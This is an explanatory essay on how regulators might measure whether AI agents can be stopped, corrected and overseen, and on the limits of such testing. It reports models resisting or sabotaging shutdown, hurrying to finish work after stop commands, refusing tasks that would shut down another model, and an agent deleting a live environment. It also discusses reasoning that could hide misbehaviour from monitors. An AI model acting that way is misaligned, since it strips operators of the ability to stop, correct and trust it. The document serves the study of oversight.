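Researchers can test whether people can stop an AI agent by repeatedly telling it to stop, in different circumstances, and counting how often it does. They have been doing this since 2025, and their results depend heavily on what else they told the agent. Controllability also requires that operators can correct an agent, and that somebody notices when it needs stopping or correcting.

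### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether language models would accept a shutdown before finishing a task. A model worked through a series of easy maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. It could request the problem anyway and leave the task unfinished, or try to avoid the shutdown. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when told to allow it.

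Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team ran it 1,000 times with each version of the instructions:

| What the model was told beforehand | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
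| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance to shutdown. The team counted anything other than asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit the answers early. The clearest instructions also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes done nothing as a way of accepting a shutdown.

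The team concluded that the resistance came from conflicting instructions, and that the experiment was too confusing to provide much evidence about a survival drive. The model complied every time when the shutdown came only after it had handed in its answers. The scenario was also artificial. In 89% of the runs in which the model didn't comply despite a warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may well assume the announcement is another puzzle.

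BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a small replication using OpenAI's o4-mini, with 100 runs per version. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs under Palisade's instructions, which already asked it to allow a shutdown, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted under instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post disputed that the original instructions were ambiguous, and argued that a person taking a maths quiz who was told to let somebody take their pen would not try to hide the pen. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. Google DeepMind's team tested Palisade's new wording and found that it worked less well than their own, so even instructions that look clear to a person can produce different results.

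A regulator has less reason than a researcher to care why an agent keeps running, because one that misunderstood its priorities can do as much damage as one that wants to survive. But if the same model can score 7% or 100% depending on how its instructions are worded, a legal test would have to prescribe the instructions or use the ones that customers' agents run on.

### Interrupting ordinary work

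*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests models in more ordinary situations. Each trial takes a recording of an agent working on a software task, cuts it off at a random point, inserts a request to stop and records the model's response. The study tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points each, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from their operator.

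The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In another, they planted fake stop requests in files that the agent read, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 differ widely between models:

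| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

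Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 looks much less controllable than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also usually obeyed the planted requests, while Fable almost never did. Some of Fable's disobedience was probably sensible caution about messages that anyone could have written. A test that counted only obedience would favour agents that a stranger can switch off, so tests should report compliance with genuine and fake stop commands separately.

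The signature check reduced failures in six of the seven models, and Fable's fell to zero. Part of an agent's controllability therefore comes from the software around the model. A law could require agents to be able to authenticate a stop command.

Authentication doesn't solve the whole problem, though. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models tried to finish their work before stopping. On one programming task, Kimi K3 received a warning that it had almost used up its budget and must terminate immediately. It responded by hurrying: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The wording of the request mattered here too. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to stop in 6.1% of trials overall, but in 18.2% of those where the request was simply to stop now and not continue with the task.

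This method partly answers the objection about artificial scenarios. AI judges found the tests built from developers' sessions about as hard to tell from real use as actual transcripts. However, Biyani and colleagues measured only a model's replies. They blocked its commands, and a reply that it is terminating doesn't prove that a running program has ended. The trials also begin when the request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

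These tests also cover only an agent's own shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. A company that uses one agent to manage others would need to test for such refusals separately.

### Stopping distance

None of these rates measures how long an agent takes to stop. A tester could measure the time from the operator's stop command until the last action by the agent, or by any copies or helpers it has started, takes effect.

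The acceptable stopping time depends on what the agent can do before it stops. In ten seconds, an agent that sends 300 emails a minute will send another 50, whereas one that only drafts emails for a person to send will do no harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, compares this to road traffic, where speed limits and minimum distances between vehicles ensure that drivers can brake in time. A regulator could similarly limit how fast an agent may act, or cap the damage it could do before it stops, instead of setting one time limit for every agent.

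An AI system may act to defeat its own stop mechanism, so *The Law of Stop* also recommends external safeguards that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Testers should therefore measure both how long the agent takes to halt when the operator asks it to and how long it takes someone to cut off its access from outside. The second measurement doesn't show whether the agent obeys, but it matters more if the agent is dangerous.

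### Does a correction change anything?

An agent can stop as soon as it is interrupted and still be hard to correct. *IHBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, describes a customer who interrupts an insurance claim to say that the agent should have used the work address, not the home address. The agent has to stop talking, recognise this as a correction, change the address, and continue from the right step without repeating itself. An agent that falls silent immediately but keeps the old address would pass a test of stopping even though it failed to make the correction.

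Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured how well agents that use websites respond to correction. They adapted 165 tasks, such as shopping or editing a project page, so that the user's first request was incomplete, mistaken or too specific, and a message partway through the task corrected it. An agent succeeded if it achieved what the user finally wanted.

Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, succeeded in 55% of the tasks in which the user added a requirement, compared with 13% in matching runs without the additional message. Mistral Large 3 succeeded in about 22% with the message. In tasks where the user instead corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so any success came from acting on it. Most of the improvement appeared within the first ten actions after the interruption.

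The 55% may understate how often the agent accepted corrections, because an agent can understand a correction and still fail to find the right button. A tester could separate these two kinds of failure by comparing the agent's success rate after corrections with its rate when it receives the complete request at the start. These models are also about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better, at least at finding the right button.

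In *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for military AI, Sahoo (2026) suggests measuring how much a correction changes a system's behaviour. The Correction Impact Ratio is the actual change divided by the intended change. In a hypothetical example, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4. Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

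The ratio would detect an agent that agrees to everything but barely changes its behavior. But someone has to quantify the intended change. That is easy for sensor time, but it's not clear what 60% of "be more careful with customers' data" would be.

### What can a prompt make a model do?

Researchers who apply control theory to language models ask a different question, namely what share of possible outputs some input can produce. This is called reachability. The definition in *What's the Magic Word?*, by Aman Bhargava and colleagues, has two parameters. The first, k, is the maximum length of the prompt in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The second, ε, is the tolerated share of failures. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of starting texts x and target outputs y if

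Pr(no prompt of at most k tokens leads from x to y) ≤ ε

The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. An algorithm then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make the model produce the target. They tested three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the target was the token that came next in the article, the algorithm found a prompt at least 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole range of likelihood, it succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b.

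These percentages are lower bounds, as Nosrati and colleagues also note, because a suitable prompt may exist even if the search misses it. Mathematics can supply upper bounds. *What's the Magic Word?* proves that no prompt of a given length can produce certain outputs of a self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. The limit loosens in proportion to the number of tokens, so a longer prompt may produce some of these outputs.

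Producing one token is much simpler than running an agent. *GenCtrl*, a set of tools from researchers at Apple and two universities, extends the method to conversations. In one test, a user asks for a story with a certain level of formality between 0 and 1, then tells the model how far off it was. A level counts as controllable if the model can reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings. Given five examples, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, could reach the whole range within five turns, but a third, SmolLM3-3B, could not. None of the three could reach the whole range without examples.

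Even where a level was reachable, asking for it often didn't work. In a test without examples, a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. The statistical guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, conversation openings and scoring method, so a result for formality doesn't carry over to whether an agent respects a spending limit, for example.

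The most recent work changes the model's internals instead of its prompts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, changes the activity of a small number of internal nodes and evaluates the effect in six ways. Besides reachability, these include whether reversing the change reverses the behaviour, whether a stronger change has a stronger effect, and whether the same change works on new prompts. The evaluation also checks that other behaviours stay the same. This matters for regulation because a developer has hardly corrected a model if fixing one fault creates another. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which most business customers don't have.

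For a law, it would be more useful to test two narrower questions than reachability in general. The first is whether the operator's ordinary stop command halts the agent from every situation it might be in. The second is whether any input can produce a specified harmful output, and the smaller the share of such outputs that can be reached, the better. *GenCtrl* suggests classifying outputs simply as safe or unsafe, and also testing with hostile inputs. However, a search covers only some of the inputs, so finding no harmful output does not prove that none can be reached.

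### Does anyone notice?

None of this helps if the overseer doesn't notice that something is wrong. To measure human oversight, a tester can plant faults in an agent's work, much as carmakers plant faults when testing unsuspecting drivers, and count how many the overseer reports in time to act. The tester should also count false alarms, because an overseer who stops the agent every few minutes may catch every fault but get little work done.

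A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests that good automation makes this harder. Volunteers operated a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine for them and occasionally missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When it switched between high and low reliability, they caught about four fifths. They had evidently learned when they could stop paying attention, and the operator of an agent that works well for weeks may learn the same thing.

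Most evidence about today's agents concerns how people use them. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, new users of its coding agent let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to step in only when it matters, which would be a sensible way to supervise. Nobody can confirm this without knowing how many mistakes each group missed, which could be measured only by deliberately planting faults.

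People may also notice a fault without intervening. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert in June 2026, so counting that alert as a success would make the detection rate misleading. The tester should count a fault as caught only if someone recognises it as serious and acts in time.

### A different "controllability"

Overseers can also read an AI model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. The research term "chain-of-thought controllability" could cause confusion in a statute, because it means a model's ability to shape its own written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measure this ability by giving models problems along with rules about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to think about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5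 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time. Models follow such instructions much better in their final answers.

A low score is good here, because a model that could control what it wrote in its reasoning could leave out signs of misbehaviour, which would make the model harder for people to control. OpenAI makes the same judgement in the title of *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, and announced that it would track the measure from GPT-5.4 onwards. If a law required a high degree of "controllability" without defining it, a developer could in theory cite a high score on this test as evidence of compliance, even though a high score is a warning sign.

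### Warning signs

Some researchers look for signs that humans are losing control of an AI system, rather than testing how it responds to commands. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Tkeshelashvili and others that lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), and drift in the model or its behaviour.

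These are reasonable things to worry about, but they aren't yet a measure. Someone has to decide what counts as manipulation, how often it has to happen, and whether one clear case of deception is worse than slight signs of all seven. Another problem is that most of the indicators concern the model's tendencies. A model could show none of them and still be uncontrollable in practice because its operator had no way to switch it off.

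Bollinger and colleagues focus on what people outside the company could observe. They list 12 traces and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient behaviour rate highly on both counts, as does work that is far too thorough or sophisticated for its purpose. Unexpected connections to outside systems would also reveal a lot, but outsiders can rarely see them unless a regulator has access to the data.

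Bollinger and colleagues had not tested the list against real incidents when it appeared in June 2026, because they knew of no confirmed ones. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet since May, which fits the trace about outside connections, but the public found out only when OpenAI disclosed it in July. To classify agents by counting reports, a regulator would also need to know how much people use each one, because a popular agent will collect more complaints than an obscure one even if it is easier to control.

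### Analysing the whole system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades, examines the people and equipment that are supposed to keep a system safe. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and through which signals. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe: a person or device might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these problems.

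In an analysis of OpenAI's July incident, one control action would be ending the test. OpenAI did not take this action after the June alert and took it too late in July. The analysts would then look for the reasons, such as what information the staff received from the alert and who had the authority to stop a test.

The method might also have helped with a December 2025 incident that Bollinger and colleagues describe. An Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug, selected deleting and rebuilding the live environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. An STPA team would have asked beforehand whether the agent could delete a live system without a person's approval.

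Barrett and colleagues adapt STPA to AI with a set of questions about each part of the control loop, including the controller's understanding of the situation, its sensors, and delays. They tested it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. So far, their version covers only simple arrangements while a system is in operation. It doesn't fully cover several agents working together, AI systems that modify their own training, or cases where nobody is clearly in charge.

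STPA produces a list of possible failures rather than a score, and two competent teams may produce different lists. That makes it unsuitable as a classification criterion, but a law could still require the analysis. It would also help testers decide which quantities to measure for a particular agent.

### Reading the manual

The easiest check is whether an agent's documentation explains how to stop it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, checked this as part of a broader review of what developers disclose. It found several agents that act autonomously and have no documented way to be stopped. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw them from use.

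An official could repeat this check of the documentation in an afternoon, and two officials would mostly agree on the result. But an agent without a documented stop button may have an undocumented one, and a documented one may not work. A developer could also pass by adding a paragraph to the manual. The check is suitable as a minimum requirement, since an operator can't be expected to use a control that nobody has explained, but it is a poor measure of how controllable an agent is.

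### A profile of one agent

Suppose that an online shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds overnight. Testers run the agent in its normal setting, with the shop's own staff on duty, and get these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop compliance | The agent obeys 99% of genuine stop commands |
| Time to stop | 98% of these stops take less than ten seconds |
| Correction success | The agent carries out 91% of corrections |
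| Detection rate | Staff notice 20% of planted faults before the money is gone |

The average is 77%, but the chance of stopping a faulty series of refunds is much lower. Staff have to notice the fault, the agent has to obey, and it has to do so quickly. If these steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.20 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 19%.

Another agent that scored 77% on every measure would have the same average, but its chance of being stopped in time would be 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or about 46%, more than twice as high. The average is also a poor guide to what the shop should improve, because a one-point gain in stop compliance raises it as much as a one-point gain in detection. Making the refund agent obey every stop command would barely change its 19% chance of being stopped in time, while raising the detection rate to 60% would increase that chance to 58%.

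Sahoo uses the lowest of six measures, rather than their average, as the overall score. In the drone scenario, false sensor data lowers one measure to 0.64, which triggers closer monitoring. The six measures average 0.87 at that point, which would count as normal operation.

Even the lowest score depends on how someone converts different measures to a common scale. Sahoo divides the Correction Impact Ratio by its pass mark, so the drone that carried out only 40% of a correction gets 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, which is above the 0.6 level at which this measure would raise an alert. A regulator could avoid the conversion by setting a separate pass mark for each measure in its own units, such as seconds for stopping and a percentage for detection. The refund agent would then fail on detection, however quickly it stopped.

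## Could testing ever show that a system is controllable enough?

A pass mark such as "obeys at least 99% of stop commands" is useful only if a test can show that an agent meets it. An agent that never fails in testing may still fail in use, and some researchers argue that no test of advanced AI could be good enough.

### No failures in 20 runs

Suppose that an agent ignores a stop command with probability p, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long series without failures would be very unlikely if p were large, so such a series rules out large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have given the series less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

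p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons, who might otherwise take a small study with no complications as proof that an operation is safe.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million stop commands at that rate |
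|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

The first row shows why a carmaker's trial in which all 20 drivers cope proves little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI evaluation method, which raised no false alarms on 20 components. The paper concludes only that the false alarm rate is probably below 13.9%, and only for components like those 20.

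The last column shows what a legal limit would permit. If people send a popular agent a million stop commands a day, a limit of 0.01% allows 100 failures a day. Most of them might be harmless, such as a chatbot finishing its paragraph, but even a few failures a day among agents that move money or run servers could be serious. Showing that an agent fails at most once in a million commands would take about three million runs without a failure, which is feasible for short automated tests but not for tests that need a human operator.

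Other industries can't establish very low failure rates this way either. Carmakers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34,000 years with a single test unit, to show by testing alone that they meet their ASIL D target for hardware failures. Engineers instead calculate the rate from data on the components, but nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A regulator could instead allow at most one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same assurance about the 1% limit and reduces this agent's chance of being rejected to about 8%.

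### Why the bound is too optimistic for AI

The formula assumes independent runs, but testers often produce many runs by varying a few scenarios. If an agent misunderstands one scenario, it will probably fail most versions of it, and if it handles one version well, the others add little information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research. If each scenario has m versions and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n runs are worth roughly

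n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The ShutdownMod study tested each model 9,000 times, with 60 versions of each of 150 tasks and recorded sessions. If the correlation were only 0.1, those 9,000 runs would be worth about 1,300. If every version of a task always gave the same result, they would be worth 150.

Real use also differs from testing. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. But the problem exists even without this evidence. Suppose an agent ignores stop commands in Portuguese but is tested only in English. It could pass 30,000 runs, which would put its failure rate below 0.01%, and more runs in English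 would not reveal the problem. If 5% of its users write in Portuguese, the actual rate is at least 5%, or 500 times that bound.

A clean record also stops counting after an update to the model, its instructions or its tools, unless there is good reason to think that the update didn't affect how the agent responds to commands. If the old runs no longer count, a developer that updates an agent every month and has to keep its failure rate below 0.01% would need 30,000 new runs a month.

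Finally, a failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose a million copies of an agent each have a 0.01% chance of ignoring a stop command on a given day. If the copies fail independently, about 100 of them fail every day, and staff can deal with them one by one. But all the copies run the same model and may depend on the same server to deliver the command. If they always fail together, nobody can stop any of them on one day in 10,000, and there are no failures on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a legal limit on the failure rate would treat them alike, even though the second is far more dangerous.

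### Sorting 100 models

A test used for classification will miss some inadequately controllable models and wrongly flag some adequately controllable ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are inadequately controllable, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It catches 9 of the 10 and misses 1. It also flags 9 of the other 90, so half of the 18 flagged models don't belong in the strict category.

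The share of flagged models that are false alarms depends heavily on how common inadequately controllable models are. If 1 in 100 models were inadequately controllable, the same test would flag 11 sound models for every bad one it caught. If half were, nine out of ten flagged models would belong in the strict category.

A regulator could give the 18 flagged models a second test. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 8 of the 9 bad models and 1 of the 9 sound ones would remain in the strict category. That would remove most of the false alarms, but the strict category would now miss about 2 of the 10 bad models instead of 1. If the second test resembled the first, it would repeat many of the same mistakes.

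Which error is worse depends on the duties that the strict category imposes. If it requires an outside audit that takes a week, it is reasonable to audit nine sound models unnecessarily in order to catch nine bad ones. If it imposes a ban, the developers of the nine sound models have a serious grievance.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the test's error rates. To measure them, testers need models with known flaws. A developer could, for example, train a model to ignore stop commands in a few unusual situations, then measure how often an independent team discovers the flaw. Testers also need to know how often the team reports a flaw in a sound model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with known flaws but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

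This could be a much better use of effort than adding tests to a fixed list. In the example, passing lowers the chance that a model is bad from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82. Kaur calculates that one clean result from a team with these error rates provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a list of prompts, if the prompts make a bad model fail once in 1,000 tries and an acceptable model half as often. The error rates are hypothetical, though, and a real team might be much worse at finding a flaw that nobody planted.

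### Who has to prove what

Many test results will leave open whether an agent is controllable enough. If the limit is a 1% failure rate and the test has 299 runs, a developer needs zero failures to show with 95% confidence that the agent is within the limit. A regulator needs at least seven to show with the same confidence that the agent exceeds it. With one to six failures, neither side can prove its case, so the agent's category depends on who has the burden of proof. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1% would land in that range about nine times out of ten.

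There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the model and the logs, they can usually run 30,000 trials more cheaply than an agency can, and they profit from the release. If the regulator had to prove that an agent was not controllable, developers would benefit from testing as little as possible, since an agent with no test results would count as controllable.

The main argument against a controllability threshold is that a developer can never show that an agent is controllable in every situation, so a hostile or anxious regulator could always ask for another test. Large companies can afford repeated testing more easily than small ones. A law can limit the problem by fixing the test and the pass mark in advance, but the developer then has to prove only that the agent passes that test, which may not cover some users, such as Portuguese speakers.

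The amount of proof required should depend on the stakes. Kaur derives the number of trials from how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to delay a release unnecessarily. Suppose a regulator considers the first error 100 times as bad as the second, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. Release is then justified after 915 trials without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. A regulator who followed this reasoning would require far less proof for an agent that books appointments than for one that runs a power grid.

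Kaur concludes that for the rarest failures, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several that a developer could combine, including expert assessments, exercises that simulate possible failures, and mathematical proofs.

### The argument from the halting problem

Some computer scientists think that testing has a more basic limit than sample size. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It builds on the halting problem, the task of determining from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

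Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to harm:

1. Suppose that somebody had a perfect checker, which could tell for any program and any input whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T eventually stops, and otherwise never gets to the harmful part.
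4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Since T could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there can be no such checker.

They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act. A similar result, Rice's theorem, covers every non-trivial property of what programs do. "Always obeys a stop command" is such a property, so no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

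The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can block every harmful program and also allow every harmless one. A regulator doesn't need a checker that can do this. It could reject every system that its developer can't prove safe, although this would exclude some harmless ones. The theorem also doesn't prevent an operator from cutting off a computer's power after an hour, whatever program is running. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

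### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

Roman Yampolskiy, who called AI models "ultimately uncontrollable" after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. He notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof works only for arbitrary programs, and adds arguments from several other fields.

No AI system can follow every conceivable order. An order to disobey, for example, is paradoxical because obeying it means disobeying it. But a legal test would use a short list of commands, such as stopping or changing a setting, and none of these is paradoxical.

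The argument about containment is more serious. According to earlier work that Yampolskiy quotes, most researchers in the field think permanent confinement is impossible. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a system from which no information leaks "impossible, or at least pointless", since nobody could learn anything from it. Once people read what the system writes, it can influence them. In the July 2026 incidents, much less capable systems got out through ordinary technical gaps.

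These arguments are about full control, but a legal threshold would require only a certain degree of it. Regulators already decide which airliners are controllable enough, though none is perfectly controllable. Yampolskiy could answer that a single failure of a superintelligence might be catastrophic, so no failure rate above zero is acceptable. That is a strong reply, but it depends on how dangerous the system is, not on the halting problem. For such a system, the limits of testing are a sufficient objection, because no number of clean runs can show that the failure rate is zero.

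### Proofs about particular programs

A problem can be undecidable in general while every case that matters has an answer. One example comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who described "busy beavers", simple machines that do as much as possible before stopping, to show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs. At the time, people believed that about 40 machines with five internal states would run forever but couldn't prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled them all. Its computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

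This result gives both sides some support. Researchers solved all the five-state cases despite the general theorem, but this was the first new value in over 40 years, and the machines are far simpler than any useful software. The record six-state machine that Alfonseca and colleagues mention runs for more than 10^36,534 steps.

Developers can also design a program so that a proof is possible, for instance by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building models from a limited set of operations that are proven to be aligned, and requiring that the model always stop after a finite number of steps. Ensuring that a model stops is easy, but building it from proven operations is much harder,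 because nobody has shown that such a model could do what today's large language models do.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argued that proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but this claim is less convincing now than when they made it. They also argued that people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, which no restricted program could solve.

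### What 180 million lines of proof establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. For example, experts took years to prove that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

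The libraries came with test programs that feed them large numbers of inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic turned these tests into statements about all inputs and proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The proof covers every one, so it shows that the failure rate within those limits is zero, rather than just below some bound.

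However, the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system. They don't show that the libraries compute the right answer or are free of other bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, name two things a proof checker can't determine: whether the mathematical model matches the real program, and whether the proven statement is what people wanted. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI wrote the claim in formal language but specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition was never met and the false claim became provable.

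A proof of controllability could go wrong in the same way. A developer might prove that an agent halts within ten seconds of every valid stop command, but define "valid" so that no real command qualifies. The proof would contain no errors, but it would not show that anyone could stop the agent. An inspector would therefore have to read the definitions, although the checker can verify the 180 million lines.

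With good definitions, developers could prove useful things about the software around an agent, for example that every payment passes through a check that blocks amounts over $500, or that a stop command always revokes the agent's passwords. These proofs would hold whatever the model did, as long as the hardware and the rest of the system behaved as assumed.

Proving how the model itself will behave is much harder. Researchers have managed it for small neural networks with precisely defined tasks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, including that a network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, while large language models have many billions of parameters. Even if the methods worked at that size, someone would have to define mathematically what it means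 to carry out a correction as the operator intended, which is much harder than defining the distance between two aircraft.

The proofs also don't cover what people do. A developer could prove that no payment over $500 goes through without a manager's approval, but not that the agent won't talk the manager into approving it. And a verified stop button doesn't help if staff decide not to use it, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026.

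## How might developers game a controllability threshold?

When a threshold decides a company's legal obligations, the company has a reason to aim for the side with lighter obligations. Nvidia did this lawfully when it designed a chip to fall just below the US export limits. The developer of an AI agent would have more options than a chip maker, because controllability depends on the agent, its settings, the people overseeing it and the test, and the developer can influence all of these.

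### Heavier cars in Japan

Some of the best evidence on how companies respond to such thresholds comes from Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets fall in steps as weight rises. In the 2000s, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while a car of 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. (Manufacturers have to meet the targets on average across the cars they sell.) A manufacturer could get an easier target by making a car slightly heavier, even though the extra weight increases fuel consumption.

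*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) looked at the weights of new models sold from 2001 to 2013. If manufacturers had ignored the steps, the number of models should have changed smoothly with weight, but under the older standard there were more than twice as many models at each step as at the weights around it, and 3.75 times as many as expected at 1,520 kg. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too, which rules out most explanations other than manufacturers choosing weights to suit the steps.

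Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10% of models heavier, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars waste fuel and are more dangerous to everyone outside them. By a rough calculation, the added weight causes 103 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars, a loss of about $1 billion a year.

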